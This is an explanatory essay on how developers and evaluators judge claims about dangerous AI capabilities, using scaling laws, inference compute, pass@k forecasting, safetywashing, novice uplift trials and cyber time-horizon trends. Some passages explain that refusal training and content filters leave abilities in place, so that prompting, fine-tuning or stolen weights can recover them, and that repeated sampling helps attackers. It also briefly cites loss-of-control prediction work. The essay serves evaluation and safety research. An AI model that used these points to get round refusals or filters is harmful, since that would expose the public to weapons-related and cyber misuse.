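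Scaling up reinforcement learning added little to total training compute while it made up a tiny share of that total. Suppose it starts at 1% of pre-training compute. The first tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 to 1.10 times the pre-training compute, and the second raises it to 2. The third raises it to 11, so the developer uses five and a half times as much total compute for an improvement of about the same size. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, thinks the limit of this scaling may be near. He notes that xAI reportedly used about as much compute on reinforcement learning for Grok 4 as on pre-training, some 10^26 FLOP, without a clear leap in performance, though he calls this evidence inconclusive.

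The two charts are limited evidence because they come from one company and one mathematics test. A better training method could also make the line steeper, as improved reinforcement learning algorithms did in research that Epoch AI cites. Results since 2024 also count against the more pessimistic reading. Ho and colleagues found that every model to set a new high on their scale between October 2024 and late 2025 was a reasoning model, and *Pretraining progress is mostly data* credits reinforcement learning with many of the following year's gains as well. Ord may still be right that the stage when reinforcement learning took little compute is over, but reinforcement learning has already made pre-training compute a poor guide to the capability of models trained with it.

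### Longer reasoning at the time of use

Inference compute is the compute a model uses to produce its answers. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps, and a user can pay for longer ones. Ord cites estimates that ten times the inference compute can improve performance as much as three to ten times the pre-training compute, though the benefit often levels off after a few tenfold increases. The pathogen developer's model, given ten times its usual inference compute, might then perform like one pre-trained with 1.5 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer would report 5 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute with or without the extra inference.

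Longer reasoning helps most on tasks that have many steps or checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. It also helps with certain kinds of misuse. Serving millions of customers at a hundred times the usual inference would be prohibitively expensive, but as Ord points out, someone seeking information about a chemical or biological weapon needs only a few good answers. That person can therefore get dangerous capabilities from more models than a company could with a mass-market product. A legal threshold based only on training compute doesn't account for this difference.

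### Many attempts at the same task

Another way to spend inference compute is to try again. If a model succeeds on a fraction p of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a model produces a working answer once in 100,000 attempts. Testers who make 1,000 attempts have a 99% chance of seeing no success. If users make a million attempts, they have a 99.995% chance of at least one success and should expect about ten. As a rule of thumb, zero successes in n attempts shows with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3/n, so testers would need roughly 300,000 attempts without a success to show that the rate is below one in 100,000.

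The danger from sampling a model many times depends on whether anyone can recognise a successful output. An attacker can run a million candidate programs against a copy of the target and keep the one that works. A novice with a million protocols for growing a virus, ten of them correct, has no easy way to find those ten. Repeated sampling is therefore a greater concern for cybersecurity than for biosecurity, unless the model or another tool can do the checking. Recognition is unnecessary when a single output causes the harm directly, such as when an autonomous agent takes a destructive action.

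Forecasting is harder for a whole set of tasks, because the average success rate doesn't determine how many tasks the model will solve after many attempts. The table shows three sets of problems with the same 1% average. In the first, every problem has a 1% chance of success per attempt. In the second, the chances vary, with many problems close to zero and a few much easier (a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 99). In the third, the model always solves one problem in a hundred and never solves the others.

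| Attempts per problem | Equal chances | Varied chances | One always solved, 99 never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 91% | 1% |

Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, studied how to use a small number of attempts to forecast the chance that a model succeeds at least once in k attempts. The usual method calculates this success rate for small values of k, fits a power law and extends it. They show that this often fails because all the fitted points come from the same few attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. The power law may also appear only at values of k too large for the testers to run.

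Their alternative estimates how the chance of success varies between problems. They fit a beta distribution to the number of successes and attempts on each problem, then use it to calculate the expected result for any number of attempts, k. They also direct more of the attempts to the hardest problems, because the result after many attempts depends almost entirely on problems where the chance of success is close to zero. The forecasts were consistently as good as or better than those of earlier methods when checked against 10,000 real attempts per problem.

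Jones, Tong and colleagues, in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), study how the chance of a given harmful behaviour varies between users' requests. The chance is almost zero for most requests but much higher for a few, and the highest chance found rises predictably as more requests are tested. The researchers extrapolate that rise to forecast the risk of behaviours such as helping with dangerous chemical synthesis across up to a thousand times as many requests as they tested.

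Both methods need a test set that resembles what users will do. Kazdan and colleagues also assume that each attempt is independent and has a fixed chance of success. A determined attacker learns from failure by reading the error message, changing the prompt and trying again, so the forecast may be too low for the users who matter most.

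## From benchmark scores to dangerous abilities

The third step in the pathogen argument goes from a test score to a real ability. Suppose the developer's forecast was right, and its 5 × 10^25 FLOP model scores 24% on the virology test. That doesn't by itself show that the model can't help a novice make a pathogen. The developer also needs to know what the score indicates about the model, and how much the model's knowledge would help someone in a laboratory.

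### What it means for a model to have a capability

According to one traditional account in philosophy, a person can do whatever they would succeed at if they tried. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt this account to language models. They count a model as able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". The background conditions include the prompt, the method of choosing each token and any software around the model. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, which doesn't require the model to have intentions.

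One way to check this is to change the input. If a model answers 57 to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model under instructions to reply 57 to everything gives the right answer to the original question but fails the first of these checks. Harding and Sharadin build the idea into a procedure for testing models:

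1. Decide what counts as success at the task, and write many test questions.
2. Put the questions to the model under several sets of background conditions.
3. Discard the outputs that were not attempts at the task, using a check chosen in advance.
4. Conclude that the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions.

Refusals can greatly change what a score means. Suppose a developer's model refused 70 of 100 virology questions and answered 24 of the other 30 correctly. It scores 24% on the whole test, but 80% on the questions it attempted. Those 30 may have been the easiest, and Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions. The developer would need to get the model to attempt the other 70, either with a different prompt or by using a version without refusal training.

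Harding and Sharadin argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training models to refuse, mostly changes how often a model tries to do something harmful and leaves the ability in place. Their evidence is that a suitable prompt or a little further training often brings the behaviour back. Similarly, a model behind a perfect content filter keeps its ability, although the system of model and filter lacks it. The developer could truthfully claim that its product can't give dangerous help, but anyone who stole the weights would have a model that can.

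A correct answer can also overstate ability. GPT-4 had largely memorised a dataset that researchers used to test causal reasoning. BERT did well on a test of logical inference partly by using crude rules, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises, and its performance fell on examples where those rules gave the wrong answer. Such overstatements weaken a developer's claim that its model can reason, but they don't undermine a claim that the model lacks an ability.

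Under this definition, a model lacks an ability only if it fails under every set of background conditions. Evaluators following the procedure conclude that the ability is absent after testing several sets. This is a sensible working rule, but an attacker can try others. How reliably a model must succeed to be dangerous also depends on the type of danger, since an attacker who can check the results automatically may need it to succeed only rarely.

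### Whether a test measures the ability in its name

Psychologists have a similar problem, because they can't measure traits such as openness to experience directly. They ask whether a test has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to. Two virology tests should rank models in much the same order if both measure knowledge of virology (convergent validity). They should also agree with each other more closely than with a history test (discriminant validity). If all three agree equally well, the virology tests may be measuring only general skill at exams. Harding and Sharadin also stress ecological validity, or how closely the test resembles the situations in which people will use the model.

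Differences in model size make the first two checks difficult. Larger language models do better on almost everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests require different skills. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among children aged 5 to 15 because both increase with age.

In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) tried to separate model size from ability, using the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score expected from each model's parameter count. Size therefore explained some, but not most, of the agreement between tasks.

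Kearns then compared statistical models of the abilities behind the scores. The standard one, factor analysis, assumes

x = Lf + e

where x is a list of a model's scores, f is a shorter list of its underlying abilities, L gives the weight of each ability in each task, and e is the part of the scores that comes from quirks of a particular test. Applied to the 19 tasks, it produced one dominant factor with 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Earlier researchers had interpreted a factor like this as general ability, but Kearns thinks it mostly stands in for model size.

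In Kearns's alternative, abilities depend on the logarithm of the parameter count, and scores follow an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Under these assumptions, the dominant factor split into two, which explained 41% and 36% of the shared variation, and a third factor explained 14%. The third factor was most strongly related to tasks that required keeping track of several steps, and it appeared mainly in the largest models.

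The case for the new model is weaker than this suggests. Using the S-shaped curve without model size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%), so the curve's shape seems to have done more than the adjustment for size to break up the dominant factor. The new factors still correlated with size. Kearns's predictions for tasks left out of the fit had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for the method used in observational scaling laws, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data included no safety tests, and parameter count is an imperfect substitute for training compute.

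A developer could still use the simplest part of the analysis. If scores on two virology tests correlate no more strongly than scores on a virology test and a history test after controlling for model size, the developer has little reason to believe that either virology test measures virology.

### Safety tests that track general skill

Many tests described as safety tests fail this kind of check. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined twelve ordinary benchmarks into a single capability score for each of 26 chat models, using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most. They then calculated how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking by capability and, for the 21 models with usable estimates, by training compute.

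| What the test measures | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising moral considerations (ETHICS) | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Resisting prompts written to defeat refusals | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| Not merely repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
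| Hazardous knowledge of biology (WMDP) | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Hazardous knowledge of chemistry (WMDP) | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Hazardous knowledge of cybersecurity (WMDP) | 0.86 | 0.86 |

A higher score is safer in the first five rows and more dangerous in the last three. Ren and colleagues report negative figures for WMDP because they reverse its scores so that higher always means safer. For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, and the mathematics sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American university entrance exams, have a correlation of about 0.82.

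TruthfulQA scores therefore correlate with general capability about as closely as scores on two mathematics exams correlate with each other, probably because a model needs to know the facts to avoid a misconception. A developer could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a larger model and then present the gain as progress on honesty, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found the problem in around half of the safety benchmarks they examined.

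The choice of metric can also make a score correlate strongly with accuracy. Researchers often use the Brier score to judge calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Across chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, while a measure of calibration error alone had a correlation of only 0.20.

A test with a high correlation can still be valid, because some dangers may depend on general skill. For hazardous knowledge, the result supports using training compute to screen models, since models trained with more compute knew more that could be misused. But the models ranged from half a billion to well over a hundred billion parameters. Rankings are easy to predict over such a wide range, and compute would probably be a much worse predictor of which of two frontier models of similar size knows more virology.

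The correlation also depends on how developers train their models. In *Deep Ignorance*, models trained on filtered data lacked much of the hazardous knowledge but showed no loss of other abilities, so tests of that knowledge must measure something more specific than general skill. A correlation measured in 2024 therefore can't establish what a particular later model knows, because its developer may have filtered the training data.

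### A laboratory trial with novices

Even a valid test of biological knowledge measures only the model, but the pathogen claim is about what a person could do with it. Harding and Sharadin treat claims about the model and claims about its use as separate, and leave the second to other work. A novice using the model has to know what to ask, notice when an answer is wrong, and carry out the procedure by hand. In a written test, the questions are already well formed and the model only has to answer them.

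The best evidence on this comes from Hong and colleagues' randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Frontier models had already outperformed experts on tests of biological knowledge, protocol development and troubleshooting, but earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work had at most ten participants or covered only short tasks. Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without help from mid-2025 language models. They registered their plan beforehand and had independent judges assess the results. They describe it as the largest public trial of how language models affect novices' performance in dual-use synthetic biology.

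Of the novices with access to the models, 5.2% completed all the tasks in the primary endpoint, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. Hong and colleagues estimated that access to the models made novices about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical single task, but the uncertainty interval included no effect.

The percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. With so few successes, the 95% interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is wide, from about 0.2 to 2.8 by a standard approximation. The trial is therefore good evidence against a fivefold increase in completion, but not against a doubling. If the models had truly doubled the rate, a trial of this size would have detected the difference less than a third of the time.

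The estimate for single tasks could also matter more than it seems. If a project depended on succeeding at three tasks, and success at each was independent, a 1.4-fold improvement on each would multiply the completion rate by 1.4^3, or 2.7. This is just inside the interval for the primary endpoint, so that result doesn't rule it out.

The trial shows that a model can score very high on knowledge tests without making novices competent in the laboratory. It is weaker evidence that models are harmless, because it tested average novices, while safety teams worry most about unusually determined or skilled people. Models have also improved considerably since mid-2025, and nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with models released in 2026.

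For the pathogen developer, a low score on a well-designed test is more informative than a high one. A model that can't answer the questions under any prompt probably can't explain the procedure to a novice either. A high score doesn't show whether a novice could use the answers, which only a test with people can establish.

### Estimating uplift without a new trial

Such trials take months, by which time the developer may have released a newer model. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose running them on some models and using the results to estimate uplift for others. Their measure is the uplift ratio

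U = performance of people with AI / performance of people without AI

where the people without AI still have search engines and other common tools. They also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether people contribute anything beyond passing on its output. If nobody succeeds without AI and some people succeed with it, U is infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model gives people a new ability.

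The researchers would then fit a regression,

U ~ β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + ... + βn × BMn

where each BM is a model's score on a public benchmark, and each β is the estimated change in uplift for a one-point change in that score. A new model's benchmark scores would give a predicted uplift, and the developer would run a human trial if the prediction passed a limit set in advance.

There is some precedent for using cheap tests to predict the results of an expensive one. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, report a correlation of 0.84 between scores on simple component tests and failure rates in longer simulations across 13 models. Human trials are much scarcer than simulations, and biology has one large public trial. A regression with three benchmarks and a constant has four coefficients, so it would fit the results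 of four trials almost perfectly whether or not benchmarks predict uplift. Benchmark scores also tend to rise together, as Ren and colleagues found, which makes it hard to work out how much weight each benchmark should get.

Measured uplift is unstable when few people succeed. In the laboratory trial, U for the primary endpoint is 5.2/6.6, or 0.79. One more success in the group with AI would have raised it to 0.99. Vaccaro and colleagues want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest worrying effect, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. At the completion rates Hong and colleagues observed, a trial with 153 people is large enough to meet that standard for a fivefold uplift, but a developer worried about a twofold uplift would need many more participants.

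Researchers can't ethically ask volunteers to build weapons, so they must use harmless proxy tasks, which adds another inference from performance on the proxy to performance on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest describing tasks by their features and measuring how similar they are. Before relying on a proxy, researchers would check that it predicts performance on similar safe tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation. That threshold is low, since it leaves up to three quarters of the variation unexplained, and the dangerous task may be less similar to the proxy than any of the safe tasks are.

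### Trends in cyber capability

Testers can measure dangerous abilities more directly in cybersecurity, because a model can attack a simulated network without a human intermediary and without hurting anyone. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, measures how long a human expert would need for the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. It first estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and later revised that to 4.7 months. By the time of its May 2026 analysis, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, newer models had exceeded both trends.

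The revision matters a lot for planning. Suppose the best model can complete one-hour tasks, and a security agency expects serious trouble when models can complete tasks that take an expert a 40-hour week. Reaching that level requires 5.3 doublings, or about 43 months at the slower rate and 25 months at the faster one. An agency that relied on the slower rate would have 18 months less to prepare than it expected, and the latest models suggest that even the faster rate is too slow.

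These are trends over time, not scaling laws in compute. From one model to the next, developers increase training compute, improve their training methods, add post-training and let models work longer on each task. The trends combine the effects of all these changes, so nobody can use them to predict how much training compute it will take to produce a model that can complete a 40-hour attack.

A time trend includes improvements that a compute figure leaves out, but it gives no reason why the growth should continue. If investment in compute slowed, or a new training method worked unusually well, the rate could change without any earlier sign in the data.

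### Task length and where the tests run out

METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI models work autonomously, publishes a similar and better-known series, based mostly on software tasks. It estimates a model's time horizon in three steps.

1. Find out how long skilled people take to complete each task.
2. Let the model attempt the tasks, and fit an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
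3. Read off the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

If a model's fitted success rate is 80% on tasks that take a person one hour and 20% on tasks that take a person 16 hours, its 50% horizon is four hours, halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The model may finish a four-hour task much faster than a person would.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR put the horizon at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR had estimated that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. At that rate, starting from GPT-4, the horizon would have reached just under two hours by February 2026, less than a sixth of the figure reported for Claude Opus 4.6.

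Recent data seems to have given a better forecast than the longer history, at least for six months ahead. METR's January report also gave a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024. Starting from GPT-5, this rate predicts a time horizon of about 15 hours for February 2026, while a doubling time of four months predicts 10 hours and one of seven months predicts 6.5. The measured value was about 12 hours, between the two faster forecasts. The comparison is rough because METR corrected its method in March 2026, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

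A 50% success rate is also an arbitrary standard for danger. A company may need a model to succeed almost every time, while an attacker with many targets might accept one success in ten. The same model would achieve that lower rate on tasks longer than its 50% horizon. The UK institute estimated that METR's 80% horizon doubled every 4.2 months, so growth was also fast at a stricter standard. Neither horizon directly measures the ability to attack a defended network, where alarms go off and mistakes have consequences.

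METR's tests have reached the limit of what they can measure. To locate the 50% point, METR needs tasks on both sides of it, including enough that the model usually fails. It evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and put its horizon at at least 16 hours. In May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Longer tasks are expensive to build, because METR also has to find out how long they take skilled people. Until METR has longer tasks, its results can show that a new model's horizon exceeds 16 hours, but not by how much, and they can't support a claim that the model is incapable of a week-long attack.

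## Extrapolating without knowing the mechanism

Scaling laws, hinting and time trends all extend an observed pattern to untested models, and none requires knowing how a model does the task. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes neural networks as grown rather than built. Training finds a way to do the task, and researchers typically don't know what it is.

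A scaling relation can support screening claims and many forecasts even when nobody knows the mechanism inside the model that produces it. For most inability claims about frontier models, however, it offers little support until researchers find that mechanism, because without it they will find it hard to predict where the pattern will stop.

### Predictable loss and surprising abilities

*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), an early paper on the problem from the AI company Anthropic, pointed out that developers could predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, because a seasonal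 average is easier to predict than a single day. They also expected the predictability of loss to speed up development, because a company that can estimate the overall return on a larger model has good reason to build it, even if it can't foresee everything the model will do.

The scoring rule probably explains much of the jump in addition performance, as Schaeffer and colleagues later argued. But better scoring doesn't help with abilities that nobody has thought to test. To show this, the Anthropic team had models predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a task the team believes no language model should perform, using data on more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Accuracy rose with model size and reached 63% for a model with 52 billion parameters, close to the 66% of COMPAS, a commercial risk score. When the prompt mentioned race, the largest model's false-positive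 rate was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, compared with 1.92 times for COMPAS.

A researcher who had measured this ability in the smaller models could probably have predicted it in larger ones, but nobody had a reason to measure it. A forecaster therefore needs a list of abilities to measure before a curve is useful. A developer with excellent forecasts for virology and hacking still has no forecast for a danger that isn't on its list.

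### Which scaling claims could be wrong

In *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) ask whether any observation could refute the idea that more compute brings more ability. The standard comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who distinguished science from pseudoscience by whether its theories are testable and falsifiable (*Falsification, Pseudoscience, Induction*, 2019).

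1. The weak scaling hypothesis is that loss on held-out data falls as a power law when compute grows. This is falsifiable, because the loss might stop falling as developers add compute.
2. On its own, the weak hypothesis is uninteresting. People care about loss because they expect a lower loss to bring new abilities.
3. What connects the two is a "compression hypothesis". To predict text it has never seen, a model has to summarise the regularities in its training data, and supporters believe that the best summary is something like a simulation of the world that produced the text.
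4. The strong scaling hypothesis is that new cognitive abilities therefore emerge as the loss falls. Emergence here means that an ability appears both sharply and unpredictably.
5. Because unpredictability is part of the definition, the strong hypothesis names no ability and no scale. If the next model can do nothing new, a supporter can always expect the new ability in the model after that.

The last step is logically sound, because no finite number of models without new abilities could refute the statement that some new ability will appear at some scale. But an unfalsifiable statement can still be a good reason for caution. A safety board that knows earlier models surprised their developers has grounds to test the next one thoroughly, even though it can't derive a threshold or a date from that history.

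Falsifiability is also a poor guide to which safety claims deserve trust. The pathogen developer's inability claim is very easy to falsify, but that is no evidence that it is true.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin want researchers to predict exactly which abilities will emerge, register the predictions in advance and use several metrics. Recent forecasts of named abilities partly meet this standard. The Stanford team's hinting forecast specified a task, a scale of 10^23 FLOP and a score, so it could have been badly wrong. But the team tested its method on a published suite of models, and a forecast of a known result is weaker evidence than one registered beforehand. Snell and colleagues avoided this weakness in their APPS forecast, but outsiders still can't check it.

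Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also want a theory of why a model of a given size should have a given ability, and these forecasts don't provide one. They doubt, too, that the usual tests measure what they are meant to. They consider IQ scores for language models meaningless, such as the 150 that commentators have given GPT-4, because the models' results don't show the pattern of correlations that makes the tests valid for people. Even a long run of successful forecasts would cover only the abilities that somebody had named. The strong hypothesis is also about all the other abilities, so it would remain as hard to refute as before.

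### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and humans

Toxicologists have long had to draw conclusions about subjects they can't test. The philosopher Daniel Steel examined how they do it in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, which Trott reviews at length in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*. In the simplest approach, which Steel calls simple induction, researchers assume that what holds in rats also holds in people unless they know a reason why it wouldn't. But this makes extrapolation easiest when researchers know least about rats and people, because they then know of no differences that would count against it.

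Checking that the same mechanism operates in both species would be an improvement, but it leads to what Steel calls the extrapolator's circle. To confirm that the mechanism in people matches the one in rats, researchers would already need to know how the substance affects people, which is what they were using the rats to find out.

Steel's way out is comparative process tracing. Researchers work out the full causal chain in the animal, then compare only the stages at which the two species are most likely to differ. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, writes such a chain as

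C → X → A → Z → B → E → Y

where C is exposure to a substance, Y is cancer, and the letters between them are steps in the body's processing of the substance. Suppose that every effect of C on Y has to pass through E, which makes E a bottleneck. If exposure changes E in people as it does in rats, then any differences at X, A, Z or B are too small to block the effect, and researchers don't have to examine those stages separately.

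Steel's example is aflatoxin, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but studies did not find this effect in mice. People exposed to it had more liver cancer, but many of them were infected with hepatitis B, a major cause of the disease. A controlled experiment on people would have been unethical, so researchers needed to know whether people respond more like rats or more like mice.

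Researchers compared how mice, rats and humans process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice detoxified the product very effectively, while rats and humans did not. In rat liver cells, the product bound to DNA and led to a characteristic mutation, which researchers also saw in human cells in the laboratory. Rats were therefore a better guide to the effect in humans than mice were. As Trott notes, humans had more altered DNA than rats, so the effect in rats may be a lower bound for the effect in humans.

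Howick, Glasziou and Aronson (2013), in *Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation*, reply that this doesn't escape the circle, because the comparison required studies of human metabolism that made the animal studies redundant. But the animal studies don't seem redundant, since the human laboratory evidence covered metabolism and DNA damage, while the rat studies supplied the evidence that this damage goes on to cause tumours. It is harder to answer their other objection, that researchers may be wrong about where the bottleneck is, or that a substance may cause harm by a route that bypasses it.

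### Small models as laboratory animals

Developers extrapolate from a series of small models to a large one, much as researchers extrapolate from rats to people. Ganguli and colleagues warn that harms studied in small models may not reflect what happens in larger ones, and Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, asks when a mechanism found in one language model should also exist in another. Neither applies Steel's account to safety claims about a model that doesn't exist yet. The comparison with rats is still useful, although large models don't differ from small ones in the same ways that people differ from rats.

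Extending a scaling curve because nobody knows a reason why it should bend is simple induction. Short extrapolations with a fixed recipe have better support, because researchers have checked similar ones. For longer ones, Khosrowi's analysis shows what else a developer would need to know. He distinguishes differences in the value of a variable, in the strength of its influence, and in the structure of the mechanism. In his simplest case, one more unit of a cause changes the outcome by

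b + g × W

where b is the basic effect and g is how strongly another variable, W, changes it.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each tenfold increase in compute adds 2 points to a small model's virology score, plus 0.5 points for each percentage point of biology text in its training data. The developer's small models train on 4% biology text, so they gain 4 points per tenfold increase. The full-size model will train on 10% biology text, so the developer adjusts for this and predicts a gain of 7 points. But if larger models learn more from the same text, and the 0.5 rises to 1, the gain is 12 points. If larger models answer the questions by a different method, the formula may not apply at all.

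*Transporting* introduces the formal techniques epidemiologists use to carry a result from one population to another. Khosrowi examines similar techniques in economics and objects that adjusting for W is useful only if g and the underlying structure are the same in both populations. To measure g at full scale, the pathogen developer would have to train several full-size models on different mixtures of text. The small models were supposed to avoid that expense, so the developer is back in the circle.

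Comparative process tracing is also much harder before the large model exists. Khosrowi calls the aflatoxin case attributive extrapolation, because people had already been exposed, some already had cancer, and the task was to find out whether the exposure had caused it. Predictive extrapolation concerns an effect that hasn't happened yet. His example is distributing bed nets against malaria in a place that has never had them. The nets protect people who hang them properly, but some communities have used them for fishing. Infection data collected there before the nets arrive can't show how people will use them.

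An untrained model is an extreme case, since it has no learned components to compare with those of the small models. Khosrowi suggests studying parts of the mechanism in isolation, for instance by testing the insecticide on local mosquitoes. A developer could do something similar by examining early checkpoints of the large run, but only after it has started paying for that run.

Once the large model is trained, researchers can compare it with the small models, but they can also test it directly. The small models may still help to show that the large model cannot do a task, unlike the rats, which Howick and colleagues say were redundant. Testers can try only some of the prompts, tools and modifications that an attacker might use. If researchers knew what a small model needs to succeed at a task, and could show that the large model lacks it, they would have evidence about attempts that nobody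 had made.

Researchers comparing models would first have to decide what counts as the same mechanism. Trott proposes comparing, among other things, what a component does, when it forms during training and where it sits in the network. In his study of one simple component, the timing was much more consistent across models than the position.

### Predicting and intervening

Philosophers disagree about whether a regularity such as a scaling law explains anything. Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued in 1948 that to explain an event is to deduce it from a general law and the particular circumstances. On this covering-law account, a scaling formula explains a model's loss because the loss can be deduced from the formula and the amount of compute. Critics replied that some deductions explain nothing. Anyone can calculate a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun,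 but the pole isn't that tall because of its shadow. Wesley Salmon and others preferred accounts on which an explanation identifies the causal processes that produce the event.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) offers a more practical test of causation. Roughly, X is a cause of Y if changing X, without disturbing Y's other causes, would change Y. A falling barometer reading predicts a storm but doesn't cause it, because pushing the needle down wouldn't bring on a storm.

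By this test, training compute is a cause of loss, because researchers who build a ladder of models increase the compute, keep the recipe fixed and measure a lower loss. The resulting scaling law describes a causal relationship, unlike the correlation between a barometer and the weather, even though the steps between compute and loss are unknown. Observational scaling laws are closer to the barometer, because they compare published models whose developers changed many things at once.

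By Woodward's test, the curve supports answers to questions about changing the compute, but people who want to misuse a finished model will change other things. They may fine-tune it, paste a missing document into the prompt or connect it to laboratory software, and the curve has no variable for any of these. Suppose the pathogen developer's model fails a question about growing a virus. If it fails because it lacks one fact, a user who supplies the fact will get the right answer. If it fails because it loses track of long procedures, the fact won't help, but software that keeps track of the steps might. The score is the same in both cases, so the developer can't tell which change to worry about without knowing why the model failed.

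### The case for acting without a mechanism

Doctors often use treatments without understanding how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. Insurers set premiums from death rates without knowing how any particular customer will die. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes AI research in similar terms. Neural networks consist entirely of mathematics and code, so precise theories of them are possible in principle. Because such theories are often unavailable, researchers rely on reproducible results, and scaling laws matter because they have held across many orders of magnitude.

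A regularity found in controlled experiments is also indirect evidence that a mechanism exists. *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval* points out that a clinical study can show that some mechanism connects a drug with an outcome without showing how it works. Similarly, when loss falls smoothly in repeated experiments, something fairly stable is presumably causing it.

Reasoning from mechanisms also has a poor record. Howick and colleagues describe drugs that suppress irregular extra heartbeats. Doctors believed that these beats increased the risk of sudden death after a heart attack, so they expected the drugs to save lives. In a trial with 1,827 patients, 4.5% of those who took either of two such drugs died of arrhythmia or cardiac arrest within about ten months, compared with 1.2% of those who took a placebo. The drugs had triggered a harmful mechanism that nobody suspected.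 The investigators discovered the harm by counting deaths, which didn't require a correct theory of how the heart works.

Knowledge of mechanisms has to be extrapolated too, since it usually comes from tightly controlled laboratory work. In the laboratory, the herb St John's wort increases the activity of enzymes that break down many drugs and steroids. But a clinical study suggested that it did not lower patients' levels of certain steroids, presumably because the body compensated. A safety team that finds a mechanism in a small model under artificial conditions could be misled in the same way.

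These are strong reasons not to demand a mechanism before every decision, but weaker reasons to trust a regularity outside the range in which researchers tested it. Benoxaprofen, an anti-inflammatory drug, worked in trials on people aged 18 to 65, then killed a significant number of elderly patients when doctors began to prescribe it widely. The trials were right about the people in them, but the philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues, according to *Randomised trials in context*, that a claim about anybody else needs further evidence. Howick and colleagues think doctors should have suspected the danger from the mechanism, because the liver breaks down benoxaprofen and frail elderly people have reduced liver function.

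How far one extrapolates also matters. Howick and colleagues discuss a treatment tested only on people up to the age of 60. It will probably work for someone aged 61, because the body changes slowly, but it may not work for someone aged 90. Extrapolating a curve over a threefold increase in compute is like treating the 61-year-old, provided that the training recipe stays the same. Extrapolating over a thousandfold increase, or to a new recipe, is more like treating the 90-year-old.

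A track record also needs enough cases. An insurer can check its predictions against many thousands of deaths, but a frontier developer completes only a few very large training runs. If a developer had forecast 20 dangerous abilities and never badly underestimated one, it could say with 95% confidence that its rate of bad underestimates is below about 14%, assuming the cases were independent and the next one were like them. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, it would need about 3,000 successful forecasts. Understanding a mechanism is one of the few things that could make up for so few cases, because it can give a reason to expect that the next case will, or won't, resemble the earlier ones.

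### Why the burden of proof differs

Whether a mistaken extrapolation is acceptable depends on the drawbacks, the benefits and people's values, as Trott says of Steel's examples. The same curve can therefore be good enough for one decision but not another.

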